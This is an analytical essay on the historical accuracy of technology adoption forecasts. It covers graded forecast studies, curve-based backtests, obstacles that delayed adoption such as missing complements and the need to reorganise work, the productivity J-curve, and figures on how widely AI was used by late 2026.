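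None of these conditions guarantees fast adoption. The Tablet PC was a small, mass-produced device that people could buy without needing permission, and its price was likely to fall, but few people wanted one in 2002. Solar panels and mobile phones had an easier start because they supplied electricity and telephone calls, which people were already paying for.

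## What studies of large sets of graded forecasts found

Gates's tablet forecast, Edison's hopes for classroom films and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists are famous partly because they turned out wrong. People who collect bad predictions have little reason to record the ones that came true on time. Several researchers have avoided this bias by grading every forecast they could check from a set of documents or surveys. In the two main studies of timing, events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later.

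### Early about as often as late

Mullins studied 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and RAND, an American research organisation. The documents contained 769 forecasts for ten or more years ahead. Mullins's team judged 761 of them specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435. The team then excluded 12 with extreme timing errors, which left 423.

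Of these, 152 (36 percent) came true within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. Mullins calculated that someone guessing years at random would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. The timing errors cover only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened:

| Forecasting method | Forecasts | Events that happened | Average signed error (years) | Average absolute error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
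| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 | −6.3 | 10.1 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 64 | −0.8 | 6.7 |
| Models | 108 | 63 | −1.4 | 5.0 |
| Trends, judged qualitatively | 36 | 25 | −0.4 | 7.3 |
| Trends, projected from numbers | 78 | 52 | +0.6 | 5.4 |
| Other | 15 | 13 | +0.3 | 3.3 |
| All (weighted average) | 423 | 236 | −1.0 | 6.1 |

On average, events happened a year earlier than forecast, but the errors had a standard deviation of about 8.4 years and ranged from 23 years early to 22.5 years late.

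*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasters predicted dates that were too late as often as dates that were too early. The study grew out of a project that graded 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. Mullins worked on it too, so the two results are not fully independent.

Restoring the 12 discarded forecasts would move Mullins's average to 1.8 years early, because nine of the predicted events came early and only three came late. However, five of those nine events had already happened when the forecasts were made. For example, a 1980 forecast about farmland in 2000 had already come true in 1969. The graders may have misunderstood what some of these forecasters meant.

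### Why the case histories look later

Mullins's balance of early and late errors seems hard to reconcile with Mondex, robotaxis and online courses. This is partly because the averages leave out 187 of the 423 forecasts, including some that were overdue. In 1976, for instance, NASA forecast that by 2000 the US space programme would be able to provide life support that recycled everything for large crews. That had still not happened when Mullins's team checked in 2018.

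A few such cases would change the average. If Mullins had included just 13 forecasts that were due in 2000 and still unfulfilled in 2018, and had counted each as 18 years late, the minimum possible delay, the average error would have risen from one year early to zero.

The grading rules also pulled the average towards zero. Some forecasts predicted that things would stay the same, such as one that most large farms would still be family-owned. Mullins recorded a timing error of zero if the condition held in the forecast year, and left the error unrecorded if it didn't. Mullins graded forecasts of steady growth over a period in much the same way. So these forecasts could never count as late, which probably helps explain why the median error was exactly zero for three of the five main methods.

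Most of the forecasts also weren't about adoption. Of the 435 that Mullins could check, only 128 were about technology, while 135 were about population and 91 about the economy. Two NASA documents supplied 65 forecasts, many about what spacecraft and their instruments would be able to do. Mullins sorted the forecasts by six attributes, including subject and method, but didn't separate predictions that something would exist from predictions that many people would use it. The study therefore can't show whether adoption forecasts tend to be too early.

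The forecasters also differed in how far ahead they looked. An event can't happen before the forecast is made, so one predicted for two years away can come at most two years early, but it can come decades late. Musk's promise of a car without a steering wheel in two years therefore had little room to be too cautious. About 60 percent of Mullins's forecasts were for more than 20 years ahead, which left plenty of room for events to come early.

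The forecasters had different motives, too. None of Mullins's 16 documents came from a company predicting sales of its own product, although NASA had an interest in the technology it was forecasting. Governments and international bodies produced ten of the documents, industry and research organisations produced five, and a think tank produced one. Open Philanthropy also chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins's results are good evidence against assuming that every long-range forecast is too early, but much weaker evidence about a company's five-year promise to its customers.

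### High scores from lenient rules

Some studies report much higher success rates because they ask only whether something happened by a certain date. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. They could skip unfamiliar fields, but at least four of them scored each statement. The average score was 0.76.

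A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had proved a complete system in tests, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. It still counted if the technology had arrived 15 years early. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies used the technology, because armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". This may have made the forecasters look less accurate than they were. Some statements contradicted each other. For example, one forecaster expected aircraft to carry electromagnetic guns, and another expected that none would.

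*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), which the same pair wrote for NATO's military college, repeats their conclusion and puts accuracy at "76% or better". That figure is a fair summary of how often the technology existed in some form, but it doesn't measure how many soldiers had it.

Kott and Perconti also summarise a 2002 study by Richard Albright, who graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in *The Year 2000* (1967) as very likely by the end of the century. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but fewer than about half were correct in every other field. Mullins graded 32 forecasts from the same book, on a wider range of subjects, and counted 12 as successes. Mullins counted a forecast made in 1967 and due in 2000 as a success only if the event happened between about 1990 and 2010, so an innovation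 that arrived in 1980 would fail as too early, although Kahn and Wiener would have been right to expect it by 2000.

#### Japan's expert surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, using the Delphi method. The experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The median date they give becomes the forecast. The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics, some of them repeated. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels judged around 70 percent of these topics to have come true at least in part by the end of 2009.

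The panels didn't compare the expected and actual years, because it was often difficult to say exactly when something had happened. A technology expected in 1983 could therefore arrive in 2008 and still count as a success. The 70 percent figure shows that the experts often picked technologies that eventually worked, but not that they knew when. Yokoo gives two examples of dates that kept moving:

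| Survey | Expected year for preventing the spread of cancer | Expected year for citywide traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | No forecast | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 2003 |

Some years have two cancer forecasts because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. By the ninth survey, the experts expected a drug that prevents the spread of cancer to be in general use in 2032.

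The experts also sometimes predicted dates that were too late. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015, 18 years too late. Yokoo blames medians, which hide the views of a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

Yokoo also lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. But the panels judged all 13 only "partially realized", and their judgments were generous. One of the topics was artificial intelligence that mimics how the brain thinks. The experts had expected it in 2017, and the panel decided it already partly existed in 2009.

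A follow-up covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including topics from the fifth that earlier panels had marked as unrealized. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the share that had come true at least in part was again about 70 percent. The researchers first looked for press releases and news articles, then sent experts a questionnaire about the unclear cases, and finally asked panels to settle the results. Japan's science policy institute published its own report on the topics, *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kuroki and Yokoo, 2023).

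Each of the Japanese topics concerns one of four stages: explaining something scientifically, developing it, putting it to practical use or seeing it become widespread. Comparing success rates across these stages would directly test whether adoption is harder to predict than invention, but the institute's summary gives only a single rate for all four.

#### How the results compare

The scores depend heavily on what the graders counted as correct:

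| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | All subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology in 2020 | Working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
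| Yokoo | Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | At least partly true by 2009 | About 70% |

The scores are about twice as high when graders ignore early arrivals or ignore the expected date altogether. The forecasts also differ in subject, so the grading rules may not explain the whole gap. But a claim that experts get 70 percent of their forecasts right is easy to misread as a claim about timing.

TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, has the closest thing to a graded set of adoption forecasts. Its experts predict when 30 percent of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti cite the project's own finding that its errors averaged "+3/-1 years" for forecasts made ten years ahead. If the plus sign means late, the late errors were larger than the early ones, as in most of the case histories. However, TechCast apparently relied on experts' opinions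 to decide whether adoption had reached 30 percent, which is weaker evidence than sales figures or a household survey.

### Which fields and methods did best

Forecasters have been most accurate about computing and communications. Albright found this for civilian forecasts from the 1960s, and Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern for military forecasts from the 1990s. The military forecasts scored an average of 0.87 for technologies that handle information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as vehicles and armour. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at visible targets scored only 0.50. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. In Japan, a high share of information technology topics were fully realized, while transport and energy had low success rates.

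These studies used different forecasts and mostly different graders, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Albright suggested that the forecasters of 1967 could already see computers becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful. But the high scores are mostly for predicting whether the technology would work. Mondex and tokenized bonds, also information technologies, worked years before many people wanted them.

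Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's study, with 17 successes out of 91, while technology forecasts had 47 out of 128. Mullins couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the subject and how much from the methods, because about half the economic forecasts used games and scenarios.

Projections of numerical trends succeeded 49 percent of the time and expert opinion only 17 percent. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects which documents were sampled and what subjects they covered. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one RAND survey published in 1964. The numerical projections came from three documents on other subjects, with success rates ranging from 20 percent for a UN report on agriculture to 68 percent for a NASA report on space.

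Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than random guessing doesn't follow for expert opinion, which had a success rate below the 21 percent expected from guesses. The statistical test showed only that this shortfall might be due to chance. In an appendix that restores the discarded forecasts, experts succeeded in 9 out of 61, which is worse than guessing by a margin that is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

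The studies also disagree about the accuracy of expert forecasts and of long-range ones. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. But in Mullins's sample, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at all, the lowest share of any major method. Fye and colleagues also found that success fell sharply beyond ten years, whereas Mullins found almost the same success rate for forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years.

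### Two gradings of famous futurists

Graders can also reach opposite conclusions about people who predict the future for a living. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists, most of them from a list on Wikipedia. Many made predictions too vague to score, and most of the others were right 10 percent of the time or less. A few months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had published a more favorable assessment, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. It relied on a grading of predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

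The results differ partly because the forecasters did. Several of the people on Luu's list were famous for bold claims about the future, while Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous mainly for their novels. Luu also graded more strictly and objected that the grading Karnofsky used gave credit for predictions that were only loosely right. Japan's panels also had to decide how strictly to grade each topic they marked as partly realized. The looser standard is enough for judging whether futurists notice important trends, but deciding when to build a factory requires the stricter one.

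### Testing forecasts on 120 adoption curves

Wagenvoort backtested forecasts of how widely people would use a technology, with historical data on 120 technologies (including medieval monasteries). A backtest gives a forecasting method only the data available up to some past date, then compares its predictions with what happened next. This avoids the problems of vague wording and lenient graders.

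Wagenvoort's preferred method uses an S-curve that doesn't have to be symmetrical:

$$Y(t) = \frac{L}{\left[1 + e^{-\beta k (t-t_0)}\right]^{1/\beta}}$$

As in the logistic curve, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ sets the curve's position in time. The new term, β, controls the curve's shape. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary logistic curve, in which growth is fastest at half the ceiling. Wagenvoort found that a β of about two-thirds worked well across the 120 technologies. With that value, growth peaks at about 46 percent of the ceiling, and the last users take a little longer to arrive. Fitted in hindsight, this curve explains 93 percent of the variation in the data.

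Forecasting is much harder than fitting a curve afterwards. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its eventual ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the level it later reached, even for dates far in the future. While growth is still close to exponential, a factor-of-two error in the level corresponds to a timing error of about 1.7 years at a growth rate of 0.4 per year, and about 7 years at 0.1. Forecasts from the Gompertz curve, a popular S-shaped curve, were systematically too low, and the Bass model also performed poorly.

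Wagenvoort's method gives a range of outcomes as well as a single figure. The ranges are well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of outcomes fall inside the 90 percent ranges. Wagenvoort's ranges came close, but they were somewhat too narrow for high outcomes, so he widened them. He used the same 120 technologies to decide how much to widen them, so the final calibration looks slightly better than it might in a new test. Leaving out any one technology barely changed the result.

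A more serious limitation is that every technology in the sample succeeded. Wagenvoort started with 1,362 data series and kept only technologies that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling. A product that stalled early, as Mondex did, might never leave enough data to be included. Anyone who applies the method to a new product therefore assumes it will succeed, as does a forecaster who borrows Bass parameters from past successes. The selection may also exaggerate how much faster new technologies spread than old ones, because recent technologies that spread slowly haven't yet matured enough to qualify.

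Even with these advantages, the ranges for a technology at an early stage are very wide. Wagenvoort's central forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 TWh a year, with a 90 percent range from 13,000 to 470,000 TWh, a 36-fold difference. By contrast, Citi's high forecast for tokenized assets in 2030 is three times its low one. Citi was looking less than five years ahead, but the market had reached only 0.3 percent of the size Citi expected.

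## Which conditions went with long delays

Electronic cash, tokenized assets, self-driving cars, online school courses and AI in radiology all spread more slowly than their promoters expected. The table compares them with five technologies that spread quickly and rates seven obstacles that people often blame for delay. "Yes" means the obstacle was serious. "Partly" means it was less serious, or that the supplier could remove it without much help.

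| Technology | Pace | Missing complements | Many parties must move together | Old method good enough | Licensing and liability | Rare failures matter | Long-lived old equipment | Work must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic cash (Mondex) | Slow | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Tokenized assets | Slow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving taxis | Slow | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
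| Online high school courses | Slow | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| AI replacing radiologists | Slow | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solar panels | Fast | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Mobile phones | Fast | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| M-Pesa in Kenya | Fast | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Pix in Brazil | Fast | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
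| Electric cars in Norway | Fast | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Three obstacles separate the slow technologies from the fast ones fairly well. None of the fast technologies required people to reorganize their work. A supplier or government could also provide any complements they lacked. For example, a mobile phone company could put up its own masts, but a maker of radiology software can't change how insurers pay hospitals. Rare failures were also less serious for the fast technologies. The owner of a broken solar panel loses some electricity, while a self-driving car's mistake can kill someone.

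The other four obstacles affected both slow and fast technologies. All the slow technologies competed with something that already worked, but so did solar panels and electric cars, which spread quickly. Licensing helped delay the first commercial mobile phone service in America by twelve years, but mobile phones spread quickly afterwards. Pix needed Brazil's banks to act together, and the central bank ordered them to. Governments also helped solar panels through subsidies in Germany and electric cars through car taxes in Norway.

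Counting obstacles doesn't work as a forecasting method. Mondex and solar panels each have two "yes" ratings, but Mondex failed and solar grew faster than almost anyone predicted.

### Missing complements

The clearest study of complements comes from chip-making. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Each new generation of tools could print finer circuits than the last, but some needed masks and resists that nobody could yet make well enough. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied all ten generations that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. They measured how long each took to overtake the previous market leader:

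| Masks and resists for the new tool | Could the old tool still improve much? | New generations | Average time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | No | 4 | 3 years |
| Ready | Yes | 1 | 7 years |
| Not ready | Yes | 3 | More than 11 years |
| Not ready | No | 2 | Never |

One of the slow generations used light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. Its tools went on sale in 1988, but existing resists didn't work well at that wavelength. The number of conference papers about the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as that number fell. Meanwhile, better masks let the older tools print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500. The new tools took eleven years to lead the market.

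Lithography is a good test because the main customers wanted the same thing throughout and could buy a tool without waiting for other chip-makers to do so. Demand and network effects therefore can't explain the differences. But two of the four groups contain only one or two generations, and Adner and Kapoor measured how much each old tool improved after its rival went on sale, which a forecaster would have had to guess.

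Farmers can seem reluctant to adopt a technology when they lack something they need to use it, as happened with hybrid corn, a higher-yielding crop that American farmers took up from the 1930s. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each area and compared the curves' starting dates, slopes and ceilings. The study covered 132 farming districts in 31 states, according to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020). Parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948.

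Alabama's farmers had no suitable hybrid seed to buy for most of the time they seemed slow to adopt it. Griliches (1960) explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, and that good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, where they expected the most profit. Hybrid corn therefore had a different capability date in each place, like Waymo's taxis.

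### An existing method that is good enough

Once seed was available, farmers with more to gain switched faster. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent nearly everywhere. On land that produced 50 bushels an acre, a 20 percent gain is 10 bushels, but on land that produced 20 bushels it is only 4. With a logistic slope of b, the time an area takes to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling is:

$$\frac{2}{b}\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx \frac{4}{b} \text{ years}$$

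A slope of 1 therefore means four years, and a slope of 0.5 means eight. The slopes were highest in and around Iowa and lowest in parts of the South. The ceilings varied too. Farmers in most of the Corn Belt eventually planted hybrids on nearly all their corn land, but those in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota stopped at 30 to 60 percent, because the extra yield on poor land didn't reliably pay for the seed.

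Edwin Mansfield applied a similar method in 1961 to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Stokey reports that it took 7.8 years on average for half the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. Mansfield measured profitability by dividing the payback time firms normally required by the innovation's payback time. An increase of 1 in that ratio raised the slope of the adoption curve by 0.53, enough to shorten an eight-year spread to about four years. Innovations that cost more relative to a firm's size spread more slowly.

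Mansfield's equation fits the data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but it uses six fitted numbers to explain twelve innovations, which makes the fit less impressive. All twelve eventually reached every firm, so the equation can't show what stops an innovation from spreading.

The cost of the old method can matter more than the price of the new one. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910, and prices fell most sharply before 1920, but few did. Farming with horses took more labour, but labour was cheap. Wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s. They then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War, and farmers switched rapidly. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, whose 2014 study Stokey describes, built a model based on these costs that closely matches the slow spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960. A forecaster who tracked only tractor prices would have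 expected the switch much too early.

### Coordination, licensing and rare failures

Research on diffusion offers less evidence about the other obstacles in the table. Reviewing the field in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield concluded that an innovation spreads more slowly if users need new knowledge or habits, or if several organizations have to coordinate. Mansfield also notes that some branches of the painters' union refused to use spray guns, which their employers could easily have bought.

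The best evidence on coordination comes from comparing Pix, which Brazil's large banks had to join, with the shared card networks that large American banks resisted in the 1970s. The effect of licensing is harder to separate from that of safety, because regulators are often strictest where failures do the most harm. Griliches, Mansfield, and Adner and Kapoor didn't measure whether the risk of rare but deadly failures slowed adoption, so the evidence that it does comes mostly from robotaxis and radiology.

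### Electric motors in factories

Factory electrification, a famous example of slow adoption, faced several obstacles at once. Electric motors were driving factory machines by about 1884. But they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Electricity therefore took about 35 years to reach half of factory power.

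In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. Factories went electric in two stages:

1. Under "group drive", an electric motor turned a section of shaft that drove several machines. Owners could add motors to an old factory, but its layout stayed much the same.
2. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

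David and Wright argue that owners delayed electrifying mainly because their steam-powered factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators and individual towns stopped regulating utilities. In the 1920s firms built many new factories designed to run each machine on its own electric motor. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

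Electricity was only part of the cause. The United States cut off mass immigration from Europe at about the same time, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had another strong reason to use labour more efficiently.

Newer research also suggests that factories may not have been slow to benefit. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used data on industries and counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. Output per worker rose and factories reorganized quickly after electricity arrived. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, attributes delays partly to the need for better power transmission and finance.

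If these studies are right, much of the national delay was a wait for cheap electricity, and factories reorganized fairly quickly once they had it. The distinction matters to a forecaster because power stations and electricity prices are much easier to track from outside than whether thousands of managers are ready to redesign their factories.

Old equipment probably delays adoption less in general than the story of steam-powered factories suggests. Mansfield tested whether innovations spread more slowly when they made durable equipment obsolete, and the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. Solar panels and electric cars spread quickly despite competing with long-lived equipment, though their spread looks fast partly because forecasters measured new capacity or new sales. In 2024, fully electric cars made up 89 percent of new car sales in Norway but only about a quarter of the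 cars on its roads.

### The productivity J-curve

Even after people adopt a technology, its economic benefits can take years to appear. Computers are the standard example. A quarter of employed Americans used one at work in 1984 and 46 percent did in 1993, according to census surveys cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). But US productivity growth didn't pick up until the late 1990s.

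In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that part of this delay comes from how statisticians measure investment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys computers and moves 10 workers to redesigning its procedures, so output drops to 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the 10 workers are building something valuable. Later they return to production, and the redesigned firm makes 112 units. Measured productivity rises by 24 percent, although the firm is only 12 percent more productive than when it started.

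Measured productivity dips and then rises over time in a rough J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure when hidden investment related to computer hardware and software is counted.

In 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, compared industries to estimate how long investment in computers and communications took to raise productivity growth. It slightly reduced growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, such as software, data systems and reorganization.

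Peng found that the industries that gained most had invested most in redesigning work, and were not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. This supports the "work must change" column in the table, but the delay had other causes too. Chips and telecoms equipment were expensive throughout the 1980s, and many uses, especially the internet, became valuable only once enough people were connected.

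### Have adoption lags shortened?

Adoption lags have probably shortened, at least for the first stages of adoption. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. Comin and Hobijn measured from invention, so their average includes years when a technology didn't yet work well. Recent lags may also look too short, because a 60-year lag for a technology invented in 1980 can't appear in the data until 2040.

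Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they started using new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. A forecaster who looks only at the first users in each country would miss the growing gap in how widely technologies are used.

Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, measured the time from a breakthrough to the first usable product. They put it at 14 years for electricity and six years each for computing and AI. The result depends heavily on which milestones they chose. They date the first usable electrical product to the Niagara power line of 1896, although Edison was already selling electricity in New York in the early 1880s. Counting Edison's service as the first usable product would remove most of the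 14 years.

The figures on use at work are more convincing. About 42 percent of employed Americans used the internet at work by 2001, six years after it opened to commerce. Computers reached a similar share 16 years after the first mass-market models. But the internet spread faster partly because employers had already bought the computers it needed.

Economic effects may also be arriving sooner. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power, which spread from the late eighteenth century, brought significant productivity gains only after 1830. Computers brought such gains within a few decades.

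### Why forecasters missed visible obstacles

Many of these obstacles were visible at the time. Zucker pointed out within months of *Disrupting Class* that the cheap courses it described didn't exist, and shopkeepers in Swindon could see that cash worked. Even specialists who knew the obstacles well set dates that were too early. Rahul Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the chip industry had published plans for new lithography tools to become mainstream in three to five years. More often than not the tools took twice as long, and many never became mainstream.

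#### Judging from demonstrations

A good demonstration proves much less about reliability than it seems to. By the same calculation as for road deaths, a single perfect 20-mile ride only rules out, with 95 percent confidence, cars that fail more often than about once every 7 miles. Human drivers in the insurance institute's study of Waymo crashed about once every 246,000 miles. Karpathy could have had the same perfect ride in 2014 whether the car was nearly ready or needed another decade of work.

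Early products can also make people too pessimistic, as the clumsy mobile phones of the early 1980s reportedly did with McKinsey's consultants.

#### Fitting curves to early users

The first users of a technology are usually the ones who gain most from it. Hybrid corn started in the areas where adoption later proved fastest and reached the highest levels, so a forecaster who applied Iowa's curve to the whole country would have overestimated how fast and how far it would spread. *Disrupting Class* had the same problem. It extended a curve based largely on students who had no other way to take a course to students who already had a teacher.

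Wagenvoort's simulations showed that curves fitted to early data often put the ceiling on adoption too low, even when all the users are alike. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how much later users differ from early ones, which the early data can't show.

#### Planning from the inside

People planning a project tend to imagine the steps it needs and underestimate the time they will lose to problems they haven't thought of. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 55, a delay ratio of 1.6. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days.

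The Australian Securities Exchange made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Four years after it first announced a launch date for its blockchain system, the launch was still at least two years away. The exchange might have made a better estimate by looking at how long other exchanges had taken to replace their settlement systems than by reviewing its own remaining tasks again.

Planners also tend to assume that the old technology will stop improving. In its 1991 plan, the chip industry expected the 248-nanometre tools to reach their limit at features of 250 nanometres. When their replacement ran late, engineers kept improving them, and by 2001 the tools could print features of 130 nanometres.

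#### Commercial interest

The clearest comparison between a seller's forecast and an outsider's comes from the Tablet PC. Microsoft's sales forecast for 2003 was more than four times Gartner's, which proved almost exactly right. The comparison is less clear for tokenized assets, because McKinsey also advises banks, but the forecast BCG wrote with an exchange for those assets was eight times McKinsey's for the same year.

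We can't tell from these comparisons whether the sellers believed their own forecasts. A carmaker that privately doubted its date could still have gained by announcing it, because investors were punishing companies that seemed old-fashioned. If some carmakers did this, some of the famous errors were due more to advertising than to poor judgment.

Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation either. The expert panels behind the Horizon Reports and Japan's technology surveys weren't selling the technologies they assessed, yet they repeatedly pushed back some of their predicted dates. Hinton also wasn't selling radiology software when he advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

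### How well the explanation holds up

Ten technologies are too few to test seven obstacles. The "missing complements" and "work must change" columns each have three "yes" ratings, all of them for slow technologies. If someone placed three ratings at random among five slow and five fast technologies, all three would land in the slow group one time in 12:

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{10}{120} = \frac{1}{12}$$

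With seven independent columns like that, the chance of at least one such pattern would be 46 percent, and the chance of two or more would be 11 percent.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. The table rates mobile phones as only partly lacking complements because companies went on to build the masts and improve the batteries. A careful analyst in 1983 might have put "yes". Hindsight could also have affected the choice of obstacles, since people looking for the cause of a delay tend to pick something the slow technologies had in common.

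Comparing the same technology in different places avoids some of these problems. M-Pesa did far better in Kenya than in South Africa, and electric cars spread much faster in Norway than in the United States. The technology was almost identical in both cases, so local conditions must explain the difference. Griliches' comparison of farming districts is the strongest evidence of this kind because it covers so many places.

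But an explanation of past differences may not predict new ones. Mullins tried to build a statistical model to predict which forecasts would be accurate from features such as subject, method and horizon, but couldn't find one that worked. The features didn't include missing complements or the need to reorganize work, so the failure doesn't refute this explanation, but it does show that plausible reasons for success can have little predictive value.

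Adner and Kapoor made one relevant prediction. In a 2011 draft of their paper, they argued that hydrogen fuel-cell cars would not threaten petrol cars for many years after the fuel cells themselves were ready, because building the fuelling network would take decades. Toyota began selling a fuel-cell car in 2014, and such cars still made up a tiny share of sales a decade later. The prediction has been right so far, but it was fairly safe and gave no exact date.

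A fair test would start with a large set of old adoption forecasts, chosen before anyone checked their outcomes and including forecasts for products that failed. Raters who didn't know the outcomes would score each obstacle using only documents from before the forecast. They would then predict a delay ratio for each forecast and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as doubling every predicted wait. Unresolved forecasts would have to stay in the sample, recorded at their minimum delay.

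If 60 percent of forecasts with few obstacles came true on time, compared with 30 percent of those with many, such a test would need about 42 forecasts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The hardest part would be finding raters who don't already know what happened to technologies like solar panels and mobile phones, so the test would work best on obscure products or on forecasts whose dates haven't passed yet.

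## How far AI use had spread by late 2026

By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI every week, mostly generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In the United States, workers used AI during about 6 percent of their working hours. These figures measure different stages of adoption.

### Users around the world

OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Over 100 million of them, or roughly one in 12, paid. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts Facebook's time to a billion users at eight and a half years, even though Facebook counted monthly users, and a monthly count reaches a billion more easily than a weekly one.

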